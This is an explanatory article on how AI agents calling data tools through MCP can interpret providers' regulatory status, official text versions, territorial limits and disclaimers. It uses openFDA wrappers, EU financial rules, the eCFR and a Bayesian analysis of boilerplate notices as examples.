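# How AI agents should treat the regulatory status and disclaimers of the data sources they call

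## Tools, data sources and the notices that come with them

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps to complete a task for a user. Many of these steps are calls to tools, which are functions that run outside the AI model, such as searches, database queries or calculations. A tool that looks things up draws on a data source, meaning a body of information and its publisher. Agents that work in medicine, finance and law need these sources because answers in those fields often depend on a detail, such as a dose, a price or the current wording of a statute, that the model may have learned incorrectly or not at all.

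Some data providers hold a regulator's permission for what they do and others do not. Many sources also carry notices, for example that accuracy is not guaranteed, that certain uses are forbidden, or that the data cover only one country. A person who looks something up by hand can read these notices and decide how much weight to give them. When an agent does the lookup, the notices arrive as a few lines in a reply meant for software, if at all, and the user may see only the final answer. The agent and its developers therefore have to work out what each notice means for the user's question.

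### From the question to the answer

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its customers an AI assistant. The chain is the deployer, the firm or person who puts an agent to work for users. A customer who takes warfarin, a prescription drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether it is safe to take aspirin too. The agent looks both drugs up in openFDA, the public data service of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, rather than relying on what its model learned in training. *TxAgent* (2025) describes a real research agent of this kind, which analyses drug interactions using 211 tools that cover every drug the FDA has approved since 1939. It reached 92.1% accuracy on open-ended drug questions.

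Agents and tools need a common format for requests. A widely used one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. *What is Model Context Protocol?* (Anthropic, 2025) compares it to USB-C, one plug for many devices. In July 2026, the announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main developer kits.

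Under MCP, a program known as a server offers tools, and the application that runs the agent can connect to many servers at once. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol sets out the path of a call. For the customer's question it runs like this:

1. The application asks each connected server for its tools, with a request named `tools/list`. The servers return the name of each tool, a description in plain language and the inputs it needs. The application merges these into one list for the model.
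2. The model compares the customer's question with the descriptions and picks a tool, say one that searches drug labels. It writes out a call with "warfarin" as the drug name.
3. The application catches the call and sends it to the right server as a `tools/call` request.
4. The server turns the call into a query to openFDA and receives openFDA's reply.
5. The server returns that reply, or some version of it, and the application adds it to the conversation.
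6. The model reads the result, repeats the process for aspirin if it needs to, and writes its answer to the customer.

The model reaches openFDA through a server. Unless the deployer has added instructions, it must judge the source from its training, the tool's description before the call and whatever the server returns afterwards. Whoever runs the server writes the description and any annotations on the tool's behaviour. The Model Context Protocol specification requires applications to treat those annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. It also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, though a customer on a pharmacy's website would have little basis for deciding whether to refuse.

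### What openFDA sends back

FDA's Office of Health Informatics runs openFDA, which went live on 2 June 2014. According to openFDA, the aim was a portal that would let developers use public FDA data in their applications quickly and easily. A reply from the service comes in JSON, a text format made of labelled fields, and has two parts. Trimmed, and with descriptions in place of the links, a reply about drug labels looks like this:

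```
{
  "meta": {
    "disclaimer": "Do not rely on openFDA to make decisions regarding medical care. ...",
    "terms": (link to the terms of service),
    "license": (link to the data licence),
    "last_updated": (date),
    "results": (number of matching records, and which of them follow)
  },
  "results": (the matching drug labels)
}
```

The second part, "results", holds the label information the agent requested. A label here is the full document that goes with a medicine, with sections on its approved uses, dosage, warnings and interactions with other drugs. The interactions section matters most for the customer's question. The first part, "meta", describes the reply and links to the data licence. This licence is the owner's permission to copy and use the data, not a regulator's permission to sell a drug or give medical advice.

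Even the date in "meta" needs some care. In the sample reply in openFDA's *Understanding the API Results*, `last_updated` is 2 December 2017, but the record beneath it describes a catheter recall that began in May 2019 and ended in September 2020. Someone may just have pasted a newer record under an older header. openFDA's *Drug Labeling Overview* lists a weekly update schedule for drug labels but shows "null" for the date of the last update.

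A disclaimer is a provider's statement that limits what it promises, what it is liable for or how people may use its data, and an agent can learn very different things from the different kinds. The US drug regulator opens its openFDA disclaimer with "Do not rely on openFDA to make decisions regarding medical care" and goes on to advise readers to "assume all results are unvalidated". The customer at the pharmacy is making such a decision. The disclaimer is odd because the regulator publishes the text of drug labels and invites developers to build applications on it, but warns people not to rely on it for the medical decisions that drug labels are meant to inform.

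Part of the explanation is that drug companies submit the labels, which openFDA then converts to JSON. According to openFDA, FDA has neither altered nor verified the content, and the text may differ from the label FDA approved or the one on products now on sale. FDA does not review and approve most over-the-counter medicines, which matters here because one of the two drugs is aspirin. Companies may sell these medicines if they follow published rules known as monographs. So although the service carries FDA's name, FDA is roughly vouching only that these are the latest documents the companies have filed.

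The rest of the warning is harder to use. openFDA puts the same sentences above device recalls and a count of controlled drugs, so they do not help an agent judge whether the passage on warfarin and aspirin is sound. An agent that refused to answer whenever it saw them could use openFDA for almost nothing medical, but omitting them would leave the customer unaware that FDA does not vouch for the text.

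### A wrapper in between

Anyone can build an MCP server, and several developers outside FDA have built one for openFDA. Such a server is a wrapper, which is software, often by a third party, that passes a publisher's data to an agent. A wrapper can change either part of the reply, though the example has so far assumed that it changes neither.

The server in Pipeworx's *fda_drug_labels* returns only the total number of matches and the labels themselves, dropping the disclaimer, licence link and date in "meta". Developers who follow its set-up instructions register the server as "openfda", so an agent that calls it gets label text under FDA's name without FDA's caveats. Another wrapper, BioMCP, whose code appears in Glama's *openfda_label_searcher*, takes only the number of matches from "meta" and appends a disclaimer stored in the wrapper itself, so the agent receives a warning but no date.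 A third wrapper, listed in Glama's *Unofficial FDA MCP Server*, combines live openFDA replies with patent and other data from a local store, so even a faithfully copied date would cover only some of the data.

Changes to "results" can do more harm. The wrapper in PyPI's *FDA MCP Server* cuts each section of a drug label to 2,000 characters to save space. If the only sentence about aspirin in warfarin's interactions section came after that point, the agent would read the section without it.

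The best record of such errors comes from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard, which maintains ToolUniverse, the toolbox that TxAgent uses. Notes in the lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.openfda_tool* describe a search for the boxed warning (the most prominent kind of warning on a US label) of Albuminex, a product made from blood plasma. The tool returned real label text, but it was the boxed warning of docetaxel, a cancer drug. The tool had searched ingredient lists as well as drug names, and one docetaxel product contains Albuminex. It had also kept only labels with a boxed warning, which excluded both genuine Albuminex labels because they correctly have none.

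A less obvious fault concerned missing sections. Newer prescription labels store their warnings under a different field name from older ones. In August 2026 the developers found that 43,486 of 261,639 labels had the newer field but not the older one. When a tool queried the older field on one of these labels, it got an empty result and a report of success, which an agent could easily take to mean that the drug had no warnings. Giapreza, whose main safety problem is blood clots, was one of the drugs affected. The lab has since added safeguards against both faults.

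The customer's drugs are also hard to match by name. In a sample of 100 labels that matched "warfarin", Zitnik Lab found that openFDA had not resolved the product's name for 74, so a wrapper needs its own rule for whether to include those labels in the answer.

A wrapper's description can also make stronger claims than the publisher does. The tool description in Zitnik Lab's *Openfda Label Tools* presents the result as "the complete FDA-approved prescribing information" and as "the authoritative source" for it in the US, but FDA warns that the text may not match the approved label. The model reads the lab's description when it chooses a tool, before it has seen any disclaimer. The same wrapper also marks any section it has shortened and adds notes on missing warnings that openFDA's raw reply lacks. A good wrapper can be safer to use than the service behind it, but an agent has to judge the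 wrapper developers' work separately from FDA's.

FDA's regulatory standing does not extend to the tools that serve its data. Its approval of warfarin covers the drug, not whether a given server retrieves the right label. Some providers make this clear in their terms. RegDataLab's *Terms of Service*, which cover a commercial wrapper, describe the underlying FDA data as public domain and the firm's presentation of it as the firm's property, and warn customers not to treat the service as a substitute for official FDA records. The National Library of Medicine, also a US government body, asks developers in the *Terms Of Service* for its drug-name services to display a notice that the library neither endorses nor is responsible for their product.

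Server names are also a poor guide. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, two servers may have the same name, and applications should not rely on names to tell them apart. The official MCP Registry authenticates who published a server, according to the protocol's documentation. That would expose an impostor, but it would not have caught the Albuminex error.

The customer's answer depends on several parties. Drug companies write the labels, the FDA publishes them, a third party runs the wrapper, and the pharmacy chain deploys the agent. The customer then decides whether to take the aspirin.

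### Five separate questions

The question "Can the agent trust this source?" combines several questions, and a notice may be relevant to only one of them.

- *Is the content right?* For the customer, this means whether the passage on warfarin and aspirin is accurate and current, and whether it belongs to the right drug. FDA's general disclaimer barely helps to settle it. A comparison with the approved label would.
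- *May the provider supply it?* This depends on regulatory status, meaning how the law classes a provider, a publication or a product. Some activities need authorisation, a regulator's permission to carry them on. A wrapper that passes on label text and a service that tells patients what to take may fall into different classes.
- *May this user use it for this purpose?* Accurate and official data can still carry a use restriction. The US database of medical devices contains category names that belong to a private body, the GMDN Agency. Under the National Library of Medicine's *Terms of Use*, nobody may extract them to build commercial services or to train AI without a licence from the agency.
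- *Does it apply in this place?* FDA's labels describe products for the US market. A customer in Germany may hold a box with the same drug name and a different leaflet.
- *Who answers for errors?* If the wrapper returns the wrong drug's warning and the customer comes to harm, the loss might fall on the wrapper's developer, the pharmacy chain or the customer. Each may have tried to settle the matter in advance with a disclaimer of its own.

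The answers can differ just as easily outside medicine. A website that is not authorised to give investment advice might list yesterday's closing share prices correctly and also tell readers which shares to buy. The missing authorisation is a serious problem for the recommendation but hardly affects the prices, which an agent can check against the exchange. Similarly, a tenant in England might ask an agent how much notice a landlord must give, and the agent might find the official text of the Scottish statute. The text is accurate, the government publishes it and anyone may copy it, but it does not apply to that tenant.

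## What authorisation, official status and territorial limits establish

Words like "authorised", "official" and "approved" can describe a provider, a publication or a product. An agent that confuses these will treat a source as having a status that belongs to something else.

A provider's status determines whether it may carry on a business. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU financial regulator, registers credit rating agencies, which rate how likely borrowers are to repay. A registered agency must follow rules on independence and method, but ESMA does not approve each rating. A publication's status determines which version counts when two differ, such as a printed regulation and the text on a website. A product's status concerns one item on sale, such as a drug that the FDA has approved for stated uses in the United States.

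A data licence is separate from authorisation, official status and territorial limits. A bank can buy the right to copy data from a firm that no regulator has examined, and a registered agency can refuse to license its ratings to the bank.

An agent that summed up the pharmacy's warfarin lookup as "FDA-approved data" would be moving the drug's status onto the database.

### What a licence covers

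Financial regulators mostly license activities, such as advising clients or managing their money. Supplying facts usually needs no permission. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court had to distinguish publishing from advising.

Christopher Lowe ran a company registered as an investment adviser with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Lowe was then convicted of several crimes, including misappropriating a client's money and tampering with evidence to cover up a fraud on a client. In May 1981 the SEC revoked the company's registration and barred Lowe from associating with any investment adviser. Lowe kept publishing paid newsletters. The main one, which had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, commented on the markets and recommended particular shares to buy, sell or hold. A little over a year later the SEC went to court to stop the newsletters,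 arguing that Lowe was advising without registration.

The SEC had a good case on a plain reading of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Act defines an adviser as anyone paid to advise others about securities, including "through publications or writings", but it excludes the publishers of any "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". An appeals court held that Lowe's newsletters fell outside this exclusion, and compared the ban to stopping a disbarred lawyer from selling legal advice. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its brief to the Supreme Court that government may license a profession even when licensing indirectly affects speech.

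The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe. The majority read the Act's history as showing that Congress wanted to regulate personalised advice, which an adviser fits to one client's portfolio and needs. Lowe's newsletters gave every subscriber the same recommendations. The majority also held that "bona fide" describes the publication rather than its publisher, so Lowe's convictions did not disqualify the newsletters. They qualified because they offered disinterested commentary rather than promoting shares in which Lowe had a stake, and because he had not timed them to market events. One newsletter, advertised as twice-monthly, had appeared only eight times in 15 months, but the majority still found it regular enough. Three of the eight justices who took part agreed with the result but based it on the constitutional right to free speech.

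The dispute was about permission to publish, and nobody in the case contended that the newsletters had contained anything false. An agent that took the SEC's revocation of the publisher's registration to mean that the figures were wrong would have had no evidence for that conclusion. Lowe had also advertised a weekly service of price charts but never published an issue. The majority had "no doubt" that the law protected factual information about past transactions.

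The trial court did, however, bar Lowe from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and Lowe did not contest the ban on a hotline for personalised advice in the Supreme Court. An agent is often closer to the hotline than to the newsletter. If a user describes their savings and asks whether to sell some shares, and the agent answers by applying a newsletter's recommendation to those savings, the agent has turned impersonal advice into personal advice. The deployer may therefore need to register even if the publisher does not.

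### Should an agent avoid unlicensed sources?

Take again the website that lists past share prices and gives investment tips, and suppose that its owner appears on no regulator's register. A cautious developer might want the agent to reason like this:

1. The provider has no licence.
2. What the provider does requires a licence.
3. A provider without a required licence is unreliable.
4. An agent should not rely on unreliable providers.
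5. So the agent should not rely on this website.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them can fail.

A provider's name can be missing from a register for several reasons, so a search may not settle whether the provider has a licence. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009), which governs credit ratings, lets a registered agency endorse a rating that another agency in its group produced outside the EU. The law then treats the rating as the registered agency's own, though a search for the foreign agency's name may find nothing. Names also leave registers for harmless reasons. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2025/914* (2025) narrowed the rules on financial benchmarks from January 2026 and kept existing registrations valid for nine more months. After that, authorities could remove the names of firms that the narrower rules no longer covered, although banks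 could go on using those firms' indices. An agent that searched for one of these firms in December 2026 might find no entry and wrongly report that the firm had lost its permission.

The claim that the activity needs a licence is wrong more often. Lowe's newsletters needed none, and past share prices are even less like personalised advice. Sometimes the provider's country offers no licence. Many countries chose not to regulate the firms that run benchmarks at all, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *EU cuts scope of benchmarks regulation* (2025). In other cases the requirement has not yet taken effect. For example, providers of ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, will need authorisation from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) only from 29 June 2028, as Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope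 for first time* (2026) reported. Until then, a British provider without that authorisation is in the same position as its competitors.

The case for linking licences to reliability is stronger. Under the EU's credit-rating law, registered agencies must use information of sufficient quality from reliable sources, test their methods against past experience and review their ratings at least once a year. They must also publish any errors they find in their methods that affect ratings. Such rules probably improve ratings on average. A provider that ignores a licence requirement avoids this supervision, and breaking one rule is some evidence of how it treats other rules.

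But these rules govern how an agency works, and a well-run agency can still misjudge a borrower. So the same European Union law requires registered agencies to state that a rating is their opinion and that people should rely on it only to a limited degree. Banks and other large users must assess credit risk themselves and may not rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. If a bank's AI agent approved a loan simply because a registered agency had rated the borrower highly, the bank would breach that rule.

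Regulators also make mistakes. In 2026, the timetable in ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* listed 2 July to 2 August as the period for small rating firms to notify the regulator. ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026) gave the same firms until 2 November. Both are official pages from the competent authority, so an agent could have given a small firm either deadline.

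A missing licence is therefore a reason to distrust the website's tips, especially if the owner is evading a licensing requirement. It is little reason to distrust past prices that the agent can check against the exchange's figures.

That comparison also weakens the argument that agents should not rely on unreliable sources. An agent can use a doubtful source as a lead and check its information against other sources. Refusing to use the source also has drawbacks, particularly where no licensed source covers the question.

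The argument also doesn't cover an important group of cases, in which an agent should decline a source even though it is accurate. Some laws allow certain users to use a source for certain purposes only if it has the required status, however reliable it is. To decline the source, the agent needs to know only that the law requires registration for this user and purpose, and that the source is unregistered.

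### Where the law makes status a condition

Three sets of EU rules work this way, though they bind different people.

| EU rule | Whom it binds | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Supervised entities, such as banks, insurers and fund managers | Add new references to certain benchmarks that lack the right status |
| Credit ratings | Banks, investment firms, insurers, pension institutions, fund managers and clearing houses | Use ratings without the right status to comply with EU law |
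| ESG ratings | Providers, and third parties that redistribute their ratings | Issue or pass on ratings in the EU without the right status |

The duties fall on firms, not on a private saver who asks an agent about any of these. An agent therefore has to know whom it is working for and what they will do with the answer.

#### Benchmarks

A benchmark is an index used to calculate payments under a financial contract or to measure a fund's performance. *EU Benchmarks Regulation overhaul published*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that the older rule barred supervised entities from using a non-EU benchmark unless it had EU recognition, endorsement or a finding that its home country's rules were equivalent. Transitional provisions relaxed this rule until the end of 2025. Clifford Chance noted that if they had simply expired, EU firms could have lost access to many foreign benchmarks that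 they used to hedge against price changes.

The European Parliament dates the new regime from 1 January 2026. It sorts benchmarks into groups with different tests:

- *Significant benchmarks* are those behind contracts and funds worth at least €50 billion on average over six months, together with some smaller ones that authorities designate. Supervised entities may use them unless ESMA or a national authority has issued a public notice against them.
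- *Critical benchmarks, EU climate benchmarks and certain commodity benchmarks* still need an administrator, the firm that runs the benchmark, on ESMA's register before a supervised entity can add a new reference.
- *Other benchmarks* face neither test.

Using a significant benchmark used to require permission, but it is now allowed unless someone has prohibited it. An agent that learned the older rule would reject many foreign indices that banks may now use. An agent could also wrongly accept an index because it appears in ESMA's register. The register now lists benchmarks that are subject to public notices, so an index can be there because banks must stop adding references to it. The agent therefore has to read the entry as well as find the name.

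The European Union also requires supervised entities to regularly consult the register or an EU data portal that carries the same information. If a notice appears against a benchmark used in their existing contracts, they have 6 months to replace the benchmark or publicly explain why they cannot. Authorities may allow use to continue for 6 to 24 months if a sudden stop would seriously disrupt markets.

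These rules apply to references to an index in contracts and funds. A bank's agent must run the check when it drafts a loan whose interest rate is tied to an index, but not when it tells a colleague yesterday's value. The UK version of the law still generally requires an index to be on the FCA's register, so banks in London and Paris may need to run different checks on the same index.

#### Credit ratings

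The EU's credit-rating rule restricts only some uses of ratings. The firms it binds may use ratings "for regulatory purposes" only if they come from an agency established and registered in the EU. Regulatory purposes means the specific purpose of complying with EU law, or with national law that implements it. A typical case is calculating how much capital a bank must hold against a loan. The law treats endorsed foreign ratings as meeting the requirement, and under narrower conditions it also accepts ratings from foreign agencies that ESMA has certified.

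Suppose a bank's agent finds a rating of a small shipping company. The rating comes from an unregistered agency in Asia, and nobody in the EU has endorsed it. The agent must not use the rating in the bank's capital calculation, even if the agency has an excellent record, but may include it in a briefing on what analysts think of the company. EU rules are similar for prospectuses, the documents that offer securities to investors. A prospectus may cite an unregistered agency's rating but must state clearly and prominently whether the agency is registered.

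In law, a "credit rating" is an opinion on creditworthiness that uses a defined scale of grades. Recommendations to buy, sell or hold a bond are not credit ratings, and neither are opinions on what the bond is worth. An agent that applied the registration test to everything an analyst wrote about a borrower would exclude material that the rule does not cover.

#### ESG ratings

Regulation (EU) 2024/3005 (European Union, 2024), which has applied since 2 July 2026, puts the main duty on the supplier of ESG ratings. Providers that want to operate in the EU must obtain authorisation or, if they are foreign, one of three alternatives. Small EU firms can use a lighter temporary regime. The requirement does not stop a reader from looking at a rating.

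A provider's regulatory status matters to wrappers that resell its ratings. Third parties may republish an authorised provider's ratings without seeking authorisation themselves. But since 2 November 2026, according to ESMA, they may pass on a provider's ratings only if the provider has applied or notified and appears in ESMA's register. A company selling a single tool that gives agents in the EU several providers' ratings would probably count as such a third party, and would have to drop any provider that left the register.

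However, a provider can appear in the register without being authorised, because ESMA temporarily lists existing providers while it considers their applications. These providers may keep operating in the meantime. In December 2026, an agent that finds a provider in the register should therefore check whether the entry records a decision or only an application before telling a user that the provider is authorised.

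The ESG rules do not cover plain data. A company's emissions in tonnes are data, while a "B" for its climate record, produced with a set method and scale, is a rating. If an unauthorised provider's tool returned both in one reply, the agent would have to treat them differently. The definition of a rating also includes scores that software calculates from data by fixed rules, without an analyst. A deployer might therefore be issuing ESG ratings if its agent turned emissions figures into grades by a set formula and the deployer sold those grades to banks in the EU.

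### When the official text is out of date

The version of a publication with the highest status may not be the latest. US federal agencies announce new rules in the Federal Register, a daily government journal. The rules in force then go into the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), which arranges them by subject. The official edition of each CFR volume comes out once a year, but the government updates an online edition, the eCFR, daily.

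The eCFR's editors call it an editorial compilation and an informational resource, and advise people who use it for legal research to check what they find against the official annual edition, the Federal Register and a published list of changed sections. An older guide, the Office of the Federal Register's *About the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations*, states that the eCFR is "not an official legal edition". It gives the public no legal notice of a rule, and courts do not automatically accept its text.

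The office that publishes the unofficial eCFR also publishes the official annual edition, and an older guide from that office described the online text as generally current within two business days. An agent that ranked sources by official status alone would prefer the annual volume and could give a user last year's rule.

Suppose a small drug maker asks in December 2026 which warnings federal rules require on a package. The official volume with FDA's rules shows them as they stood on 1 April. If FDA changed the relevant section in September, the volume has the old wording and the eCFR the new. An agent could deal with this in four steps:

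1. Read the section in the eCFR and record the date to which it is current.
2. Compare it with the official annual volume. If the two match, the agent has the official wording, and the eCFR shows no later change.
3. If they differ, look in the Federal Register for an amendment that explains the difference, and check that it has taken effect.
4. If there is one, answer with the new wording and name the amendment. If there is none, tell the user that the texts differ and that the eCFR may contain an editing error.

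The web pages of the Federal Register are also unofficial, as its *Legal Status* notice explains, but each document links to an official PDF on another government site. An agent that has found the amendment on the web page should follow that link if the drug maker means to cite the rule in a dispute.

Some text on an eCFR page may not be in force on the date shown at the top. According to the older guide from the Office of the Federal Register, the editors sometimes inserted text that would take effect later, or that still awaited approval from the White House budget office, and marked it only with a note at the end of the section. According to the same guide, agencies may delay or withdraw a change before it takes effect, and rules lasting less than a year do not appear at all. A wrapper for legal text that shortened long sections, as one of the openFDA wrappers does, could pass on a future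 rule but cut off the note giving its effective date.

For convenience, the EU merges a law and its later amendments into one text. The merged text of the credit-rating law carries a notice that it "has no legal effect", and only the separate acts in the EU's Official Journal are authentic. The UK government's online copy of the same law, *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009), carries a warning that revised legislation on the site may not be fully up to date, and lists changes the editors have not yet made. An agent that retrieves a UK statute from that site should also fetch the list, since the text alone may not show that Parliament has changed the statute.

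### Three kinds of territorial limit

A source's status can also change at a border. A territorial limit may apply to the content, the service or the data licence:

- A *content limit* restricts where the information holds. A landlord's duties under Scottish law hold in Scotland.
- A *service limit* restricts where the provider may serve customers. A broker may have permission to deal with residents of one country only.
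- A *licence limit* restricts where people may copy, display or use the data under the owner's terms.

Suppose a user in Germany asks an agent whether a drug that only the FDA has approved is safe with aspirin. The agent can look up the US label from anywhere, so neither a service limit nor a licence limit prevents it from answering. The content limit affects only part of the label. If the label warns that taking the drug with aspirin raises the risk of bleeding, that warning also applies in Germany because it describes the drug's effect on the body. Discarding the whole label as foreign would lose this warning, which the user needs most. The statement that the drug is approved holds only in the United States, and the agent has to say so when it repeats it. The dosage instructions carry over only in part, because the body responds to a given dose in the same way but the instructions assume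 the strengths and forms sold in the US.

A statute from the wrong state is a simpler case. If a tenant in New Jersey asks about notice and the tool returns New York's statute, there is no common biology to make the New York text relevant. Even if New Jersey happened to require the same notice, the New York text would not be evidence of that.

Working out which place's law applies is often the harder part. For a tenancy, it is normally the law where the flat is. If a tenant visiting Ohio asks about a flat in another state, an agent that infers location from the internet connection will search for Ohio law and may find an official source for the wrong state. The agent should ask where the flat is, then check that the statute it retrieved comes from there, since a search tool can return a neighbouring state's law even when the query is correct.

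Whether a firm may provide an investment service can depend on where the customer lives. Suppose a user in Germany asks an agent to open an account with a US broker that is not allowed to serve German residents. The broker's published fees are correct, so the agent can quote them in a comparison. But it should not open the account, because the restriction applies to dealing with the customer. The agent should tell the user that the broker is closed to German residents, and it should not look for a way around the restriction, such as entering a friend's American address.

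Whether a provider may serve a user can also depend on who made the first contact and how often the provider supplies the data. The EU's rules on ESG ratings include a narrow exception for providers outside the EU that hold no EU authorisation. Such a provider may supply a rating to a user in the EU who asked for it entirely on their own initiative, if no authorised provider offers a substitute. The provider may not keep supplying that user "in a recurrent manner". If a fund manager in Paris has an agent request one unusual rating, the exception might apply. If the manager then sets the agent to collect ratings from the same provider every morning, the provider probably loses the exception, even though each reply looks just like the first.

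A licence limit could still apply after the agent has dealt with the other two. Suppose the US broker's website shows live prices that an exchange has licensed for display to people in the United States. The prices are correct everywhere, and reading them does not make the German user a client of the broker, but the deployer may have no right to show them to that user. That depends on the contract, which might refer to the location of the user, the deployer's office or the agent's servers.

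## What a disclaimer tells an agent

Providers state many limits like these in disclaimers, next to wording that their lawyers would attach to almost any document. An agent has to work out what each sentence does before it can act on the disclaimer as a whole. In any one sentence, the provider may deny liability, deny that the content is advice, deny endorsing someone else's material, report a fact about the data, or forbid a use.

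In 2026, London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), one of the largest sellers of market data, published an introduction to MCP in which Perkins explains how the protocol could give AI systems "trusted, up-to-date information". Below the article, LSEG warns that "no reliance should be placed upon statements contained herein" and accepts no liability for errors or for what readers do as a result. The notice covers the article, not LSEG's data feeds. Taken literally, it would stop an agent from relying even on the article's correct explanation of what MCP is. LSEG (2026) placed the same warning under a promotional page for "one of the world's most comprehensive, governed and accurate datasets".

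A no-advice notice concerns how the law might classify a service. Microsoft states in its *M365 Copilot EULA Terms* (2025) that the calculations in its investment tools "should not be construed as financial advice". This has no bearing on whether the calculations are correct, and it doesn't settle whether an agent that uses them is giving personalised advice, which was the test in Lowe's case.

No-endorsement notices matter mainly when an agent follows links. The FDA studies medical products through a system called Sentinel. The centre that runs Sentinel's website states in the Sentinel Initiative's *Disclaimer* that a link to another site is not an endorsement, so an agent that reaches a page through such a link can't present the page as backed by the FDA.

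Facts about the data are usually more helpful. Microsoft's *About the Stocks financial data sources* lists how many minutes late its share prices may be for each exchange. It gives 30 minutes for Buenos Aires, while Google's *Finance Data Listing* gives 20, so an agent has to look up the delay for the service it is calling.

The Sentinel website warns that an FDA query about a product does not necessarily mean the product has a safety problem, because the FDA sometimes queries the system just to count how often a condition occurs or to learn what the system can do. A patient who heard only that the FDA had "investigated" their drug might stop taking it. Sentinel's notice identifies a specific mistake and explains why it is wrong, unlike openFDA's warning, which appears above every kind of record.

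For a use restriction, take EnformionGO, which sells information about individuals and forbids customers to use it for choosing tenants or employees.

One notice can contain several of these kinds of statement. LSEG's begins by banning republication without written consent, so an agent that skipped the notice as boilerplate would miss a use restriction. The wording can also be ambiguous. LSEG's slides *How to optimise financial data for AI* describe the content as "not intended for trading purposes". This could be a ban on trading use, but it appears among denials of liability and describes only what LSEG intended.

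### Why boilerplate carries little information

Good and bad sources alike carry boilerplate disclaimers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little an agent can learn from them. Call a source "unfit" if it isn't good enough for the task at hand. The rule is then:

```
                              P(notice | unfit) × P(unfit)
P(unfit | notice) = -------------------------------------------------------
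                    P(notice | unfit) × P(unfit) + P(notice | fit) × P(fit)
```

P(unfit) is the chance that a source is unfit before the agent reads any notice. P(notice | unfit) is the share of unfit sources that carry the notice, and P(notice | fit) is the share of fit sources that carry it. The result, P(unfit | notice), is the chance that a source is unfit after the agent reads the notice.

In this example, all the numbers are invented. An agent could call 1,000 sources for a live share price, of which 100 are unfit and 900 are fit. Boilerplate appears on 99% of the unfit sources and 98% of the fit ones. A notice that prices are delayed appears on 60% of the unfit sources and 2% of the fit ones.

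| Step | Boilerplate | Notice of delayed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Count the unfit sources that carry it | 99% of 100 = 99 | 60% of 100 = 60 |
| Count the fit sources that carry it | 98% of 900 = 882 | 2% of 900 = 18 |
| Add them up | 981 | 78 |
| Divide the unfit ones by the total | 99 ÷ 981 = 10.1% | 60 ÷ 78 = 77% |

The agent initially assigns a 10% probability that the source is unfit. Boilerplate raises that to 10.1%, and the delay notice raises it to 77%.

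The difference arises because unfit sources are 30 times as likely as fit ones to carry the delay notice (60% against 2%), but only about 1.01 times as likely to carry the boilerplate. How alarming the wording is makes no difference. Microsoft's entry for Buenos Aires is just the number 30, but it is far more useful to someone who needs a live price than LSEG's warning that readers may not rely on its article "under any circumstances".

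More boilerplate doesn't help much either. Ten such notices would raise the chance to only about 11%, even if each were independent evidence. They aren't independent, because a provider that uses one stock clause will probably use the others.

Boilerplate isn't evidence for a source's reliability either. The agent still faces the 10% risk it started with, which may be acceptable for a casual question about a share price and far too high for a drug dose. It should check the dose because of that risk, with or without a disclaimer. Boilerplate might matter later, if the data are wrong and someone claims for a loss.

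The 77% figure depends on the task. Interactive Brokers describes delayed data as usually 10 to 20 minutes behind live prices. That delay could ruin a trade but makes no difference to yesterday's closing price. For a question about yesterday, fit and unfit sources might carry the delay notice equally often, in which case the agent couldn't use it to tell them apart.

An agent can often improve on the 77% estimate too. Some of the 18 fit sources might carry a general delay notice but show live prices for the exchange the user wants. If the provider publishes a table of delays, the agent should read the row for that exchange. If the row gives a delay of 20 minutes, the agent knows those prices are delayed and no longer needs the estimate.

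### When there is no disclaimer

With the same invented numbers, only 1 unfit source and 18 fit ones lack a boilerplate disclaimer. The chance that such a source is unfit is therefore 1 in 19, or about 5%, so a missing disclaimer surprisingly seems to halve the risk.

An agent should not take this result seriously, because it depends on a single unfit source. If 97% of unfit sources carried boilerplate instead of 99%, then 3 of them would lack it, and the chance would be 3 in 21, or 14%. Nobody knows these rates to within two percentage points. A missing disclaimer could also plausibly be a good or a bad sign, since the provider might be willing to guarantee its data or might be a hobbyist who has never spoken to a lawyer.

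A missing delay notice is better evidence. Of the 922 sources without one, 40 are unfit, which lowers the chance that a source is unfit from 10% to 4.3%. But this assumes the agent would have seen the notice if there were one. Pipeworx's wrapper removes openFDA's disclaimer from every reply, and a wrapper for share prices could do the same with a delay notice. If it removed every notice, a reply without one would leave the chance at 10%. Microsoft publishes its table of delays on a support page, so an agent that receives only a price has to look for the table.

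### Would providers write better notices for agents?

Boilerplate disclaimers are easy to add and might help in a lawsuit, so providers have little reason to leave them out. If few customers read the notices, providers have also had little reason to write anything more useful. Agents could give them a reason, because an agent can read the notice on every call and choose another source if the first doesn't suit the task.

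Whether this improves the notices depends on how agents react. If they avoid every source that admits a weakness, a provider that discloses a 20-minute delay will lose customers to a competitor that discloses nothing. It will even lose requests for yesterday's prices, which the delay doesn't affect, so its best response would be to remove the notice.

If agents check a provider's delay notice against the task, the provider loses only the requests for live prices, which it would have answered badly. Agents could also assume that a provider that doesn't state its delay probably has a long one, so providers with short delays would gain by publishing them. This works best for facts that agents can check, such as the time on a price. A false claim about how a provider tests its data would be harder to detect.

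A few signs suggest that providers will write for agents when it suits them. Enrichments, which sells data on people and companies through an MCP server, explains that its email addresses come from public sources and that the same query may return different data tomorrow. If an agent asks for a phone number, the server returns an error message explaining that no such field exists, which Enrichments says stops agents from retrying in a loop. This is one company's account, and its motive is to avoid wasted calls rather than to warn users about bad data.

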